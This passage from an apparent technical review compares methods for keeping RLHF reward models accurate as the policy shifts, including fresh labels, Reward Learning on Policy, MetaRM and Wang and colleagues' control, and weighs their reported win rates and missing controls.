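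Asghari and colleagues' main result is that fewer than 20,000 labels can match 200,000 offline ones. That saving can't be credited to fresh labels alone, because the winning method also updated both models after every batch of 64 choices, picked the pairs on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most, and changed the policy update to prevent a late collapse. They had no gold-trained policy either.

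Gao and colleagues offer a prediction in place of a measurement, based on their reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β log d). (Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and β belongs to the curve, not the KL penalty.) If fresh labels arrive in k rounds and each round covers a distance of d/k, adding up the k gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so fresh labels add βd log k. With an invented β of 0.1, a total of 60 nats and three rounds, that is 0.85 points. The second round adds a term proportional to 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29, which fits the fading gains that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds.

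In principle, a researcher could fit α and β to an uncorrected run and use the formula to estimate the fresh-labels ceiling without collecting any labels. The estimate would probably be too high. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that each round continues from the last policy. When Wolf and colleagues let their policies continue this way, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

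None of these studies supports even a rough bound on the fraction of the gap that importance weights close, but they make it likely that there is a gap to close.

### Reward Learning on Policy

Most other methods that try to keep a reward model accurate without new human labels use new responses from the policy. Reward Learning on Policy (RLP; Lang et al., 2024) runs standard RLHF once, retrains the reward model using the resulting policy's responses, and then trains a new policy starting from the SFT policy. The KL reference stays fixed throughout, so resetting it can't explain the gains.

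RLP has two variants. RLP-UML adds a term to the loss that encourages the reward model to represent what two responses to the same prompt have in common and to discard superficial differences, and it needs no new labels. RLP-SPG generates labels by treating the policy's most common answer as the best one. The original version uses a prompt only if at least five of the ten responses share a meaning, and it labels the highest-scoring response in the largest group as the winner.

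Lang and colleagues tested RLP-UML and RLP-SPG with LLaMA-7B. On AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, simulated judges gave PPO a win rate of 46.8 percent, RLP-UML 49.1 and RLP-SPG 50.2. Human judges gave them 55.1, 56.5 and 57.4 percent, respectively. RLP-SPG also led PPO by 3 points on LLMBar's 100 prompts and by 5 points on Vicuna's 80, but these leads amount to only three and four prompts.

A better argument for RLP-SPG is that its gains grew with the quality of the invented labels:

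| Source of the invented labels | Agreement with simulated annotators | AlpacaFarm win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy judges two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| Largest group, with no prompts skipped | 55% | 48.7% |
| The first reward model ranks two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| RLP-SPG | 59% | 50.2% |

The exponent sweep did not show this kind of dose–response pattern for importance weights. Length may explain part of the pattern, though. RLP-SPG's winning answers averaged 510 characters and its losing answers 449, so the reward model may have learned to favour longer answers, which the judges may also prefer.

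RLP-SPG did much worse in the 2025 study. It averaged 57.1 percent over three seeds on summarization with Pythia 1B, with a standard deviation of 9.7, compared with 62.9 for PPO and 73.6 for the corrected method. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B it reached 72.8 percent, 7.7 points below PPO. On AlpacaFarm it beat PPO by 2.3 points with Pythia and trailed it by 5.3 with Qwen.

These figures come from a re-implementation by Ackermann and colleagues, who developed the competing method. They say they found no public code, although the abstract of Lang and colleagues' paper links to it. They lowered the required group size from five responses to four and used a larger model to compare meanings, because both changes worked slightly better. They don't mention choosing the highest-scoring response in the largest group as the winner. If they left that step out, their labels were probably worse than the originals.

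RLP-SPG trailed PPO by 5.8 points for Pythia 1B, but the standard error is about as large, so the difference could be due to chance. RLP-SPG also trained on only 200,000 samples, while PPO had 300,000. The two-stage corrected method is a fairer comparison because it also used 200,000, and it beat RLP-SPG by 14.3 points, about 2.4 standard errors. Correction therefore probably beat this version of RLP-SPG on summarization. The task may not suit RLP-SPG, since a post has many good summaries.

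### MetaRM

MetaRM is closer to importance weighting, because it takes all its preference labels from the original pairs and uses the policy's responses only to decide what to learn from them. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that after PPO their reward model gave nearly equal scores to different responses to the same prompt. Each MetaRM update tries to reverse this:

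1. Score several of the current policy's responses to each prompt, and take a trial step that pushes those scores further apart.
2. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss on the original pairs at the trial parameters.
3. Go back to the parameters from before the trial step, and update them with the gradient of that loss.

Dou and colleagues interpret this as learning more from the old pairs that also help separate the new responses. The method in effect weights pairs by their gradients, while off-policy correction weights them by their probabilities.

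Dou and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare MetaRM's best Llama 2 7B policies with ordinary PPO on 100 prompts per task. MetaRM won 54 and lost 15 on harmlessness, won 65 and lost 5 on helpfulness, and won 62 and lost 31 on summaries. Human judges also favored MetaRM on all three tasks. The margins are too wide for chance, but MetaRM had three or four rounds of training, and Dou and colleagues picked the best round. Results dipped after the third round on dialogue and the fourth on summaries. Like the 2025 correction study, the comparison also lacks a control that runs PPO for several rounds with an ordinarily retrained reward model.

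Increasing the differences between a reward model's scores doesn't ensure that it ranks responses correctly. Dou and colleagues measured accuracy only on the original validation pairs, where MetaRM matched ordinary training. MetaRM's benefit could come from higher reward variance, which Razin and colleagues showed can speed up learning without improving accuracy.

### A control for extra training

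*The Flip Side of RLHF*, a recent paper by Wang and colleagues, includes a partial control. Its method labels responses as good or bad by comparing their scores with a learned prediction of each prompt's average score. This raised the reward model's average benchmark accuracy by 0.7 points with one policy and 1.3 with another. Training the model for longer on existing preference pairs added 0.4 points, so about 30 to 60 percent of the improvement needed no policy samples. Self-made labels can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 76 percent to about 69 when the plain average of the sampled scores replaced the learned prediction.

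They then trained a new policy with the improved reward model to separate its effect from that of earlier training. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, was 54.2 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for a policy trained with the original reward model. They didn't train a policy with the reward model that was only trained further on the old pairs, so the control doesn't cover policy performance, the outcome that matters most.
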